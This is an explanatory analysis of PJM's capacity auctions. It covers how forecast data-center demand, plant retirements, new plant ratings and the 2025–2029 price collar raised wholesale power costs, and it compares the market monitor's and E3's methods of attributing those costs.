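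Better evidence comes from 26 May, when 230-kilovolt lines in Data Center Alley exceeded their limits in PJM's software for several hours. This was too late to affect the first-quarter price, but it shows that lines around the data centers can reach their limits without a winter storm. Across PJM, violations on 230-kilovolt lines rose from 2,312 in the first half of 2025 to 6,403 in the first half of 2026. PJM had lowered the limit in 74 percent of the 2026 cases, a smaller share than on the 500-kilovolt lines.

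In August 2026, the analyst firm Modo Energy attributed a wider daily range of prices to higher everyday demand. Power in the four most expensive hours of the day cost an average of 60 percent more than a year earlier, and power in the four cheapest hours cost 19 percent more. Modo did not separate data centers' demand from that of other users, and August prices are weak evidence of what drove prices during a winter storm.

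Two comparisons suggest that data centers were not the main reason for the winter increase. The coldest days of January 2025 were about as cold as those of January 2026, and peak demand was higher, but the average price was little more than half as high. The 2026 cold spell lasted longer and brought far higher gas prices, neither of which had much to do with data centers. Data centers also kept running in March, but the energy price that month was only about $4 higher than a year earlier.

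## How does a forecast of future data centers raise the cost of power today?

PJM buys capacity before customers need it, so the price depends on how much electricity PJM expects them to use. It held the auction that covered January to March 2026 in July 2024. If PJM raises its forecast because it expects new data centers, it has to seek more capacity. When little extra capacity is available, the price rises for every megawatt bought in the auction. Customers pay that price once the delivery year begins, even if some of the expected data centers open late or never open.

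### How PJM decides how much capacity to buy

Before each auction, PJM calculates its reliability requirement, the amount of capacity it wants to have. PJM's *2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2024) gives most of the figures for the July 2024 auction:

1. PJM forecast a peak of 153,883 megawatts for the delivery year, 3,243 more than in the auction before.
2. It added a reserve margin of 17.8 percent to cover breakdowns and extreme weather, which made about 181,300 megawatts of power plants. PJM sizes the margin so that it should run short no more than once in ten years.
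3. It multiplied that by 79.69 percent, the average share of a plant's maximum output that it counts as dependable. The result was a reliability requirement of 144,450 megawatts of accredited capacity.
4. It subtracted 10,886 megawatts for utilities that supply their own capacity instead of buying it in the auction. That left about 133,564 megawatts to buy.

The last two figures come from *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Results* (Horger and Keech, 2024), the slides two PJM managers used to explain the outcome to members.

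Each extra megawatt in the forecast therefore added about 0.94 megawatts to the requirement. At this stage, it does not matter whether the extra demand comes from a data center, a factory or electric heating.

The requirement was 12 percent lower than in the previous auction, even though the forecast was higher, because PJM had moved some of the risk of plant failures out of the requirement and into the plants' ratings. That change also reduced the amount of supply the plants were credited with, so the lower requirement did not mean that PJM needed fewer plants.

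### How the auction sets the price

Plant owners offer their accredited capacity at the lowest price they will accept. A 100-megawatt gas turbine with a rating of 79 percent can sell 79 megawatts. Customers who agree to cut their use in an emergency can also sell capacity. Prices are in dollars per megawatt-day, the cost of keeping one megawatt available for one day. PJM ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive. It also limits the price of offers from existing plants because the auction fails its test for dominant sellers.

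PJM buys capacity using a demand curve, which gives the price it will pay for each amount. The curve slopes downward, so PJM buys some extra capacity when it is cheap and accepts slightly less than the requirement when it is expensive. If PJM insisted on buying exactly the requirement, a shortage of one megawatt could send the price to the maximum, and a surplus of one megawatt could send it close to zero.

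PJM bases the maximum price on the cost of building a new gas plant. For 2025/2026, it put that cost at $130,223 a year per megawatt, or about $452 a day for each megawatt of accredited capacity. It expected the plant to earn about half of this by selling energy, which left $228.81 a day for the capacity market to cover.

The curve stays at its maximum until supply reaches 98.9 percent of the requirement, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025). It then falls steeply until 101.6 percent and more gently until 106.8 percent, where it ends. The auction price is the price at which the offers meet the curve, and every seller receives it, as in the energy market.

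### A worked example

Suppose a grid has 100,320 megawatts of accredited capacity, and all the owners would rather sell at a low price than not sell at all. The reserve margin is 20 percent and the average plant rating is 80 percent, so the requirement is 0.96 times the forecast peak. The demand curve is at its maximum of $400 when supply is 99 percent of the requirement or less. It falls to $150 at 101.5 percent and to zero at 106.5 percent. (All these numbers are made up, but the shape of the curve is close to PJM's.)

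The table shows what happens if the forecast rises and nothing else changes.

| Forecast peak (MW) | Requirement (MW) | Supply as a share of the requirement | Price per megawatt-day | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 96,000 | 104.5% | $60 | $2.2 billion |
| 102,000 | 97,920 | 102.5% | $121 | $4.4 billion |
| 104,000 | 99,840 | 100.5% | $252 | $9.2 billion |
| 106,000 | 101,760 | 98.6% | $400 | $14.6 billion |

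Adding 4,000 megawatts to the forecast quadruples the price, even though the grid operator buys from the same plants. The first 2,000 megawatts add $61 and the next 2,000 add about $130, because supply has moved onto the steep part of the curve. At a forecast of 106,000 megawatts, the grid is 1,440 megawatts short and the price has reached its maximum, so a higher forecast would increase the shortage but not the price.

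### What happened in July 2024

PJM's real auctions followed a similar path. In the auction for 2024/2025, PJM bought 7,754 megawatts more than the requirement, at a price of $28.92 per megawatt-day. For 2025/2026, the surplus fell to 660 megawatts and the price rose to $269.92, more than nine times as high. PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024) shows that only 20.7 megawatts of year-round capacity went unsold.

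Plant retirements, a larger reserve margin and the higher forecast all helped shrink the surplus. Horger and Keech estimated that the price would have been around $100 if about 4,800 megawatts of plants that had retired, or had permission to stay out of the auction, had taken part. By the arithmetic above, a forecast about 5,100 megawatts lower would have had nearly the same effect.

Each cause looks very large when it is removed while the others stay in place. Horger and Keech warned that the separate effects add up to much more than the $269.92 price, because removing any one cause would have moved the auction off the steep part of the curve. Data centers and retirements could each account for more than half of the price by this method, so the estimates can't be treated as shares of the total.

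Prices were higher still in two areas that could not import enough capacity over the transmission lines. The Baltimore area paid $466.35, and the area served by Dominion, Virginia's main utility, paid $444.26. Both prices were at their local maximums. *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Results* (Bresler, 2024), a slide deck for state regulators, attributed the two shortages to power plant retirements and growing demand. Dominion's territory includes most of Data Center Alley.

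A local shortage can make capacity very expensive even when PJM as a whole has plenty. In the 2024/2025 auction, capacity cost $426.17 per megawatt-day in the southern Delmarva Peninsula and $28.92 in most of PJM, according to PJM's *2024/2025 RPM Base Residual Auction Results*.

### From dollars per megawatt-day to dollars per megawatt-hour

Dividing the capacity price of $269.92 per megawatt-day by 24 hours gives $11.25 per megawatt-hour, well below the $17.78 that capacity cost in the first quarter of 2026. The division leaves out the cost of capacity that sits idle most of the time. PJM bought 135,684 megawatts in the auction to cover the peak and reserves, but customers used an average of 92,568 megawatts in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics.

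Customers therefore had to pay for about 1.47 megawatts of capacity for each megawatt they used on average, which raises the cost from $11.25 to $16.49 per megawatt-hour. Higher prices around Baltimore and in Dominion's territory bring the cost to about $18. Dividing the auction's full cost of $14.7 billion by the 811 million megawatt-hours that customers used in 2025 also gives about $18. This conversion is rough because some of those customers' utilities supply their own capacity, but the result is close to the actual charge.

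The conversion also depends on how steadily customers use power. A data center that runs at a constant level needs less capacity per megawatt-hour than homes that use most of their power on hot afternoons. A large data center can still add a lot to the capacity requirement because it is running during the peak.

### Why the cost arrived in June 2025

In July 2024, PJM bought capacity for the delivery year that began in June 2025, which is why the capacity charge more than quadrupled that June. Neither the January storm nor any data center that opened that winter could change the price of this capacity.

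The capacity cost of early 2025 was set even earlier, in an auction that PJM opened in December 2022 and completed in February 2023. So when the monitor compared the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, it was comparing the results of two auctions held about a year and a half apart. The later auction used PJM's 2024 load forecast.

PJM normally holds these auctions three years ahead. It had planned the 2025/2026 auction for May 2022 but suspended its schedule while FERC considered new rules, according to PJM's *Tighter Supply/Demand Balance Drives Higher Pricing Across the Region*. It ended up holding the auction only ten months before the delivery year. A high price might still lead an owner to keep an old plant open, but ten months is too short to build a large gas plant. Only 110 megawatts of the capacity PJM bought came from new plants, and another 754 megawatts came from upgrades and additions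 to existing or planned ones.

### The auctions since then

The price has not come back down. The table shows results for most of PJM's territory and excludes higher local prices. The target in brackets is the reserve margin PJM needed to meet its once-in-ten-years standard.

| Delivery year | Auction completed | Forecast peak (MW) | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Reserve margin (target) | Capacity above or below the requirement (MW) |
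|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | February 2023 | 150,640 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% (14.7%) | +7,754 |
| 2025/2026 | July 2024 | 153,883 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) | +660 |
| 2026/2027 | July 2025 | 159,329 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% (19.1%) | +139 |
| 2027/2028 | December 2025 | 164,579 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.8% (20.0%) | –6,623 |
| 2028/2029 | July 2026 | 165,954 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% (20.0%) | –6,831 |

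The $28.92 price was unusually low, and the later prices are far above any before them. From the first auction, for 2007/2008, through the one for 2024/2025, the price for most of PJM ranged from $16.46 to $174.29.

The last four auctions cost $63.6 billion, and the monitor attributes nearly half of that to data centers, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). These totals are the price multiplied by the amount of capacity sold, so they overstate what customers pay as a result of the auctions. PJM (2026) notes that when utilities own plants or have long-term contracts, their customers are not exposed to the auction price for that capacity.

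Capacity in the 2026/2027 auction almost exactly matched the requirement. PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) puts total capacity 139 megawatts above the requirement but the reserve margin 0.2 percentage points below target. The two figures probably differ because the margin excludes some of the extra capacity held by utilities that supply their own capacity.

The next two auctions left PJM as a whole short of its capacity requirement for the first time. PJM will still have more capacity than its forecast peak demand, but a smaller reserve than its standard calls for. This raises the risk of running out of power on a very bad day, though PJM does not consider blackouts certain.

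Forecast demand has grown much faster than supply. Between the auctions for 2025/2026 and 2028/2029, the reliability requirement rose by about 11,600 megawatts, while the capacity that owners offered or utilities set aside for their own customers rose by about 3,900. PJM attributed most of the forecast growth in the last two auctions to large loads. Much of the recent increase in supply came from higher ratings for existing gas plants. In the July 2026 auction, new plants and upgrades added only 525 megawatts.

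### How the price collar came about

The steep price rise in the July 2024 auction led to a political dispute over how high the next price could go. Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, challenged PJM's price cap at FERC in December 2024. In a letter about the cap the following month, Shapiro (2025) cited the monitor's analysis of the July auction and an earlier letter from five governors who wanted changes to the capacity market.

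By early February 2025, PJM and Pennsylvania had agreed to keep the capacity price between about $175 and about $325 per megawatt-day in the next two auctions, and FERC approved the settlement. The maximum protects customers if capacity is scarce, and the minimum protects plant owners if the price collapses. PJM later extended this price collar to two more auctions, again with FERC's approval and in coordination with the governors of all 13 PJM states. The last of the four is the 2029/2030 auction, planned for December 2026.

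The collar did not affect the capacity cost in the first quarter of 2026, because PJM had held the auction for that period before the collar took effect. The price has been at the collar's maximum in all three auctions since.

The maximum price has moved slightly, from $329.17 to $333.44 and then to $325.00, because of changes in how PJM rates gas turbines rather than changes in supply or demand. PJM starts with a fixed $256.75 a day for each megawatt of a turbine's full output and divides it by the turbine's rating, which went from 78 percent to 77 percent and then to 79 percent. The 2.5 percent price drop that PJM announced in July 2026 came entirely from this calculation, even though the shortage had grown.

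### What prices would have been without the collar

After each auction, PJM reran its software with the same offers but without the collar. The results are in PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) and the reports on the two previous auctions.

| Delivery year | Actual price | Simulated price without the collar | Added cost | Added capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $388.57 | $2.9 billion | None |
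| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $529.80 | $9.9 billion | About 800 MW |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $13.3 billion | About 80 MW |

Together, the three auctions would have cost $26.1 billion more. The difference for 2028/2029 alone equals about $16 for every megawatt-hour that customers used in 2025, nearly as much as the entire capacity charge in early 2026. Some areas would have paid more than the table shows. In the July 2026 simulation, the price in ComEd's territory in northern Illinois was $776.69.

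The savings depend on what would have replaced the collar. In the last two auctions, supply fell more than 4 percent short of the requirement, enough for the price to reach the top of any of PJM's recent demand curves. PJM and Pennsylvania's utility commission had already proposed a new curve with a maximum of about $550 from 2028/2029, close to the simulated price for that year. The $13.3 billion is therefore mostly the difference between two maximum prices, both of which needed FERC's approval, and does not show that plant owners needed $554.72 to stay in business.

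### Does the collar save money or deter new plants?

The argument for the price collar is that higher prices would have secured very little extra capacity. In December 2025, an extra $9.9 billion would have secured about 800 megawatts for one year, or roughly $12.5 million per megawatt, compared with about $122,000 at the capped price. Nearly all of the extra money would have gone to plants that were going to sell their capacity anyway.

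Brattle, a consulting firm that reviewed the demand curve for PJM, also argued against allowing very high prices. Its April 2025 reviews found that doing so would make prices too volatile and give customers poor value.

Critics of the collar reply that high prices are supposed to attract investment. A power industry statement in pv magazine's *PJM Auction Results Deliver Clear Market Signal* blamed the shortage on years of "artificially low prices" and called for an end to political intervention. Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy told Howland (2026), in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, that the current system fails to bring in new capacity or encourage customers to cut their use. She warned of "an intervention doom loop", presumably one in which a price limit discourages building, the shortage gets worse, and politicians respond with more limits.

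PJM accepts part of this argument. It agreed to the collar, but its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) warns that a cap below the usual demand curve can reduce investment and supply. In that auction, the owners of about 810 megawatts of capacity asked for more than the maximum price, and PJM did not buy it.

There is also some evidence that the collar's maximum, about $325 per megawatt-day, is too low to pay for a new plant. In July 2025, PJM (2025) tested the proposed demand curve on the assumption that a new gas plant would need $380 from the capacity market. But it also tested $228 and $532 in case that estimate was wrong. At $325, a developer who needed only $228 would make a good profit, while one who needed $532 would lose money.

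PJM's simulations can't show how much capacity would have been offered without the price collar, because they reuse offers that owners made knowing the collar was in place. They also leave out any plant that a developer decided not to propose. The amount of new capacity in each auction is also hard to interpret. New plants and upgrades contributed 2,669 megawatts in the July 2025 auction, 774 in December and 525 the following July. The maximum price was almost the same in all three auctions, so the level of the cap does not explain the decline, but extending the cap might have discouraged some developers.

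Developers also faced obstacles other than price. In July 2025, PJM (2025) counted more than 46,000 megawatts of approved projects that developers had not yet built. It said many faced problems with permits and supply chains, as well as changes in project economics. A higher capacity price might help with the economics, but it would not directly fix the permit and supply-chain problems.

So far, there is much stronger evidence that the collar saves money than that it deters construction. The savings come from existing plants, and PJM can estimate them for each auction. The effect on construction depends on what developers expect after the collar ends. The current collar expires in May 2030, so it would not apply to a gas plant that opens in 2031. The plant's developer would mainly need to know whether PJM and the governors will extend the collar a second time.

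Holding auctions earlier would give developers time to respond to high prices by building before the delivery year. Brattle recommended returning to three years' notice. PJM has lengthened the notice from about 10 months in the July 2025 auction to about 18 in December 2025 and 23 in July 2026.

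## How did the market monitor calculate the data centers' share?

The monitor reran each capacity auction without data centers in the demand forecast, changed nothing else, and compared the total cost with the actual cost. By this method, data centers added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four auctions, or 46.2 percent of the total. Of those auctions, only the one for 2025/2026 affected the cost of power in early 2026. The monitor's figures imply that data centers added about $10.94 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter through the capacity market, or about 19 percent of the $58.75 increase. The monitor did not publish this estimate itself.

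### Rerunning an auction without data centers

In the made-up grid, the auction cost rose from $2.2 billion to $9.2 billion as the forecast peak grew from 100,000 to 104,000 megawatts. If data centers account for the extra 4,000 megawatts, removing them lowers the price from $252 to $60 per megawatt-day and the auction cost to $2.2 billion. The method therefore attributes $7.0 billion, or 76 percent of the cost, to data centers, although they make up less than 4 percent of the demand.

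Only about $0.35 billion of that $7.0 billion would be the cost of capacity for the data centers themselves. The rest comes from the higher price that everyone else pays.

### Existing and expected data centers

The July 2026 slides from Monitoring Analytics list the data center load in PJM's forecast for each auction. The monitor calls existing data centers' load "embedded" because past electricity use already includes it, and lists expected growth separately. The table's figures for existing data centers and for everyone else come from subtraction.

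| Delivery year | Year of forecast | Existing data centers (MW) | Expected growth (MW) | All data centers (MW) | Everyone else (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | 2024 | 3,273 | 4,654 | 7,927 | 145,956 |
| 2026/2027 | 2025 | 4,101 | 7,892 | 11,993 | 147,336 |
| 2027/2028 | 2025 | 4,053 | 13,018 | 17,071 | 147,508 |
| 2028/2029 | 2026 | 5,034 | 16,436 | 21,470 | 144,484 |

Data centers account for all of the growth in the forecast peak over these four auctions. Their load rose by 13,543 megawatts, while the total rose by 12,071, so PJM's forecast for everyone else went down slightly.

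"Existing" here means running when PJM made the forecast. Some of the 4,654 megawatts of growth in the 2024 forecast may have been running by the winter of 2026. The reruns don't test how accurate these forecasts are.

The monitor's dollar figures cover existing and expected data centers together. Splitting the dollars between the two groups in proportion to their megawatts would be misleading because the demand curve is not a straight line. In the example, removing the first 2,000 megawatts of data centers saves $4.8 billion, and removing the other 2,000 saves $2.2 billion.

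### The results

In its annual report, Monitoring Analytics attributes a total of $23.10 billion in costs to data centers across the first three auctions, and it gives separate figures for the second and third. Subtracting those two figures from the total leaves $9.33 billion for the first auction, which covered 2025/2026.

| Delivery year | Actual cost | Cost without data centers | Added by data centers | Share of actual cost | Increase over the rerun |
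|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | $14.7 billion | $5.4 billion | $9.3 billion | 63.5% | 174% |
| 2026/2027 | $16.1 billion | $8.9 billion | $7.3 billion | 45.1% | 82% |
| 2027/2028 | $16.4 billion | $9.9 billion | $6.5 billion | 39.6% | 66% |
| 2028/2029 | $16.4 billion | $10.1 billion | $6.3 billion | 38.2% | 62% |
| All four | $63.6 billion | $34.2 billion | $29.4 billion | 46.2% | 86% |

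The last two columns express the same dollars in different ways, and the monitor has used both. The annual report gives the increase over the rerun (82.1 percent for 2026/2027), while the July slides give the share of the actual cost (38.2 percent for 2028/2029). Comparing those two numbers directly would make the data centers' effect seem to have fallen much more than it did.

Even without data centers, the 2025/2026 auction would have cost $5.4 billion, more than double the previous auction's $2.2 billion. By this method, data centers account for about three-quarters of the actual increase between the two auctions.

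The "$13 billion" and "$13.8 billion" in the May 2026 news coverage refer to the same total, $13.77 billion for 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 combined. Bloomberg rounded it up, and Marshall appears to have dropped the decimals. Both left out the $9.3 billion from the 2025/2026 auction, the largest amount of the three auctions.

Data centers pay for capacity too, so other customers don't bear the whole $29.4 billion. In the 2028/2029 forecast, data centers make up about 13 percent of peak demand. If they all open and pay in proportion to that share, they will cover about $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion, and the extra cost to everyone else will be about $4.2 billion instead of $6.3 billion. If some don't open, other customers will pay more.

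### What the data centers added per megawatt-hour

For January to June 2026, Monitoring Analytics attributed $11.11 of the $114.50 total cost to data centers.

Spreading each auction's data center cost evenly over 12 months reproduces the figure:

1. January to May fall in the 2025/2026 delivery year, so they take five-twelfths of $9.33 billion, or $3.89 billion.
2. June falls in 2026/2027 and takes one-twelfth of $7.27 billion, or $0.61 billion.
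3. The sum is about $4.49 billion. Dividing it by the 404.7 million megawatt-hours that customers used gives $11.11.

For January to July, the same steps give $10.48 out of a total of $116.53. Monitoring Analytics also published $10.48 in August.

Neither the April slides nor the May press release gives an equivalent figure for the first quarter. The same arithmetic gives an estimate of $2.33 billion, which is three-twelfths of $9.33 billion. Customers used 213.2 million megawatt-hours, according to Monitoring Analytics, so the estimate is $10.94 per megawatt-hour.

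| Month in 2026 | Data centers' part of capacity cost (estimate) | Increase in total cost from 2025 | Data centers' part as a share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $9.78 | $99.66 | 10% |
| February | $11.21 | $49.35 | 23% |
| March | $12.09 | $19.01 | 64% |
| Quarter | $10.94 | $58.75 | 19% |

The share varies so much mainly because energy prices soared in January and then fell.

A second method gives nearly the same answer for the quarter. Data centers accounted for 63.5 percent of the cost of the 2025/2026 auction. Applying that share to the quarter's $17.78 capacity charge gives $11.29, or 19.2 percent of the price increase.

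The 19 percent is probably a little too high, because data centers must have added something to the capacity cost in early 2025 too. The monitor's figures don't include a rerun for 2024/2025, but capacity cost only $3.57 per megawatt-hour that quarter, so data centers can't have added more than that. Subtracting the full $3.57 leaves $7.37, or about 13 percent of the increase. By the monitor's method, data centers caused between 13 and 19 percent of the increase through the capacity market.

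Without the $10.94, wholesale power would still have cost about 61 percent more in early 2026 than in early 2025. This figure excludes any effect data centers had on energy and transmission prices.

### Would supply have been the same without data centers?

In its reruns, the market monitor assumed that plant owners would have offered the same capacity at the same prices without data centers. That assumption is fairly safe for the 2025/2026 auction, because ten months' notice was too short for developers to build large new plants. Capacity had also been very cheap in the previous auction, so probably few owners were keeping old plants open because they expected data centers to raise the price.

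The assumption is weaker for the later auctions. After July 2024, owners knew that capacity was expensive and had a reason to upgrade plants or delay closing them. Without data centers, some of that capacity might not have been available. If so, the rerun prices would have been higher, and the monitor's figures overstate the data centers' effect.

The figures could also be too low. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) argues that uncertainty about data center growth, along with possible changes to the market's rules, discourages investment in new supply. If developers would have built more without that uncertainty, the reruns include too little supply.

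The monitor expects supply to respond eventually. In a passage of its June 2025 analysis quoted by the American Public Power Association, it wrote that if new data centers had to bring their own power plants, "the slower underlying dynamic of organic load growth and incentives would play out". Ordinary demand would still grow, but slowly enough for investors to react. The reruns measure the cost of adding a lot of demand before supply can catch up, which is likely to be higher than the long-run cost.

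### Why the shares can add up to more than 100 percent

Suppose the extra 4,000 megawatts in the example come half from data centers and half from electric heating. Removing either one lowers the forecast to 102,000 megawatts and the cost from $9.2 billion to $4.4 billion. Each therefore appears to cause $4.8 billion, or 52 percent, of the cost. But removing both saves only $7.0 billion, less than the $9.6 billion total of the two separate savings.

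The order matters because each addition costs more than the one before it. Data centers add $2.2 billion if they are added before the heating and $4.8 billion if they are added after it. One way to divide the cost is to average the two figures, which gives $3.5 billion each. Economists call this the Shapley value. The monitor's method in effect always adds data centers last, which produces the highest figure for them as long as the price is below its maximum.

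The same thing happened in the real 2025/2026 auction. The monitor's rerun without data centers lowered the total cost by 63.5 percent, and Horger and Keech's estimate for retired and exempt plants works out to a drop of about 63 percent in the main price.

The monitor tested possible causes in separate sets of auction reruns. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) was the second set, and the data center analysis, published almost 11 months after the auction, was the seventh. The 19 percent estimate for the first quarter shows how much of the increase customers would have avoided without data centers. As with the auction results, another cause could have a similar share, and the two could overlap.

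### How the price collar changes the answer

The data centers' cost fell from $9.3 billion in the first auction to $6.3 billion in the fourth, while their forecast load nearly tripled. The price collar is the main reason, because extra demand no longer raises the cost once the price reaches its maximum.

Adding the collar's savings to the monitor's figures gives a rough estimate of what data centers would have cost if the price had not been capped. The table uses PJM's estimates of the savings, except for 2026/2027, where it uses Monitoring Analytics' slightly higher estimate of $3.2 billion.

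| Delivery year | All data centers (MW) | Cost added in the actual auction | Rough cost added without the collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | 7,927 | $9.3 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/2027 | 11,993 | $7.3 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 2027/2028 | 17,071 | $6.5 billion | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/2029 | 21,470 | $6.3 billion | $19.6 billion |

This calculation assumes that the auctions without data centers would have cost the same with or without the collar. That is plausible because the rerun costs imply average prices of roughly $180 to $200 per megawatt-day, well below the maximum. The last row also depends on the higher maximum price of about $555 in PJM's simulation.

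The collar's minimum price may also have affected the reruns. The minimum was $177.24 in the 2026/2027 auction, according to RTO Insider, and the rerun for that year implies an average price of about $181. If the monitor left the minimum in place, it may have stopped the price from falling much further, and the $7.3 billion would be an underestimate.

When the collar was due to expire before the 2028/2029 auction, the monitor expected the data centers' effect to increase sharply in that auction, Utility Dive reported. PJM then extended the collar, and the cost fell slightly instead. A single new data center would probably have added to the shortage in that auction but not to the price.

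The collar also leads to the odd result that, by the monitor's measure, data centers added less to the cost of power in June 2026 than in June 2025. Since June 2026, customers have been paying for the 2026/2027 auction, in which data centers added $7.3 billion, instead of the previous one, in which they added $9.3 billion. None of this affects the first-quarter estimate.

### What "not reversible" and "not competitive" mean

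The monitor, Monitoring Analytics, called the price impacts "not reversible" because PJM has already held the auctions. When the monitor published its annual report in March 2026, those auctions committed customers to pay through May 2028, and the July auction has since added another year. Capacity prices could still fall after that, because PJM sets a new price for each delivery year.

The monitor's "not competitive" judgment is broader than its data center figures. Its annual report assesses the capacity market's structure, the sellers' behavior and the results separately, and found all three not competitive. The monitor based its finding about behavior on the 2026/2027 auction, the first under a rule that let sellers include a separate allowance in their offers for the risk of performance penalties.

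More demand raises the price in the reruns even if every plant owner offers capacity at cost, so the $29.4 billion is not an estimate of how much sellers overcharged.

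## What else pushed capacity prices up?

Capacity prices also rose because power plants closed, PJM changed how it rates plants, and some usable capacity stayed out of the auction. All three reduced supply while data centers were raising the demand forecast. Most of the evidence concerns the 2025/2026 auction, in which the price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day.

### E3's estimate

The consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) attributes about half of that rise to growth in the demand forecast. Its study, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), rebuilt the 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 auctions in a simplified model and divided the price increase among its causes. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. E3 says the conclusions are its own.

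| Change between the two auctions | Effect on the price per megawatt-day |
|---|---|
| Higher forecast of peak demand | +$121 |
| More plants retiring than opening | +$89 |
| New rules on plant ratings, reserves and the demand curve | +$82 |
| Lower estimate of what a new gas plant needs to earn from capacity, and Dominion's return to the auction | –$50 |
| Total (parts differ because of rounding) | +$241 |

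Demand growth accounts for $121 of the $241 price increase, or about half. E3 attributes roughly 93 percent of that growth to data centers, which would make them responsible for about 47 percent of the increase. Demand growth's share is smaller, about 41 percent, when measured against the combined effect of the three changes that raised the price.

E3 calculated a Shapley value for each cause, averaging its effect over every possible order of adding the causes. The model is approximate. E3 filled gaps in PJM's published data with assumptions, adjusted the model to match the real results and did not simulate individual plants' offers.

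The 50 percent figure also applies to only one auction. For 2026/2027, Beer and colleagues found that growing peak demand drove much of the further increase that would have occurred without the price collar. For 2027/2028, they could not separate the effects of growing demand and slow supply growth.

Capacity added $14.21 per megawatt-hour to the cost of wholesale power in the first quarter of 2026. If demand growth caused half of that, it accounts for about $7, or 12 percent of the total increase. The monitor's method gives 13 to 19 percent for data centers, so the two estimates are closer than they first appear.

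### How E3 and the monitor can both be right

The monitor's rerun implies that data centers caused about three-quarters of the increase in the auction's cost, while E3 attributed half of the increase in price to them. The monitor removed all 7,927 megawatts of data centers from the forecast, including those already running. E3 counted only the 3,243 megawatts by which the total forecast grew in a year and treated existing data centers as part of the starting point.

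Suppose the made-up grid from earlier had a forecast peak of 100,000 megawatts last year, including 2,000 megawatts of data centers. This year, the forecast adds another 2,000 megawatts of data centers, and plants with 1,920 megawatts of accredited capacity retire.

| Case | Forecast peak (MW) | Supply (MW) | Price per megawatt-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 100,000 | 100,320 | $60 |
| New data centers only | 102,000 | 100,320 | $121 |
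| Retirements only | 100,000 | 98,400 | $120 |
| Both (this year's actual result) | 102,000 | 98,400 | $251 |
| This year with no data centers at all | 98,000 | 98,400 | $57 |

The new data centers alone would raise the price by $61, and the retirements alone by $60. Together they raise it by $191, $70 more than the sum of the two separate increases, because they push the auction onto the steep part of the demand curve.

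E3's method splits that extra $70 evenly. It attributes $96 of the increase, or half, to the new data centers and $95 to the retirements. The monitor's calculation, which is also correct and uses the same grid, removes all 4,000 megawatts of data centers and leaves the retirements in place. That lowers the price from $251 to $57, so data centers appear to account for 77 percent of the price.

E3's method is better than the monitor's for dividing responsibility among several causes, but its $96 figure is not an estimate of what customers would have saved. Without the new data centers, this year's price would be $120, a saving of $131. The monitor's method is better for estimating savings.

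*Are AI Datacenters Increasing Electric Bills for American Households?* (Mahesh, Eliahou Ontiveros and Pandey, 2026) reports that in a second rerun of the 2025/2026 auction, the market monitor removed only the 4,654 megawatts of expected data center growth, and the cost fell by $7.74 billion, or 53 percent. That reduction equals about 62 percent of the increase from the previous auction.

### PJM's new plant ratings

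PJM used to rate most plants by how often they broke down. They broke down about 5 percent of the time on average, so a typical plant could sell about 95 percent of its maximum output as capacity. For 2025/2026, PJM began rating each type of plant by how much it contributes when the grid is most likely to run short. In PJM's model, most of those hours fall in winter, when gas plants have often failed. The average rating fell to about 80 percent. Combined-cycle gas plants received 79 percent and simpler gas turbines 62 percent.

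Mahesh and colleagues write that this change made 14,000 megawatts of gas capacity disappear overnight. That figure greatly overstates the effect on the auction, because PJM lowered the reliability requirement at the same time. PJM (2024) estimated that the new rules together reduced surplus capacity by nearly 2,700 megawatts, less than a fifth of the total drop between the two auctions. It calculated that the surplus would still have fallen from about 16,000 megawatts to 3,200 under the old rules.

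The effect on cost was larger. *Testimony of Joseph E. Bowring* (Bowring, 2024), given to Pennsylvania legislators in October 2024, presented the monitor's first set of auction reruns. In a rerun that ignored local transmission limits, the old rules would have lowered the cost by $4.4 billion, or about a third. PJM accepted the size of this estimate. So little surplus was left that a change that caused less than a fifth of the drop in surplus could affect a third of the cost.

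PJM and the monitor disagree about what the $4.4 billion means. PJM says the new rules recognized an existing risk, since many gas plants had failed in the polar vortex of 2014 and again in Winter Storm Elliott. In *How PJM Is Grappling with Data Center Power Demand*, a podcast episode from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center, a guest similarly says that supply had been tightening since about 2020 "even without the data centers", and that in 2023 PJM finally accounted for how poorly gas plants perform in winter. The environmental group NRDC also names unreliable gas plants as a cause, along with data centers and delays to clean energy, in *The Real Reason Your Energy Bills Are Increasing in PJM*.

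The monitor, Monitoring Analytics, objects that the ratings depend on a small number of hours when plants performed badly, and that PJM gives whole classes of plants the same rating instead of rating each plant individually. Its 2025 annual report lists PJM's version of the ratings among "arbitrary mechanisms for raising prices".

If PJM is right about the risk, customers were paying too little for reliability before 2025, and part of the increase corrected that. The new rules raised the price whether or not they were accurate.

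### Plants kept open under special contracts

When an owner wants to close a plant that the grid still needs, the plant can stay open under a special contract, usually until new power lines can replace it. Two plants near Baltimore had such arrangements and did not offer capacity in the July 2024 auction. PJM left them out of the auction's supply but counted on them in its reliability analysis for the area.

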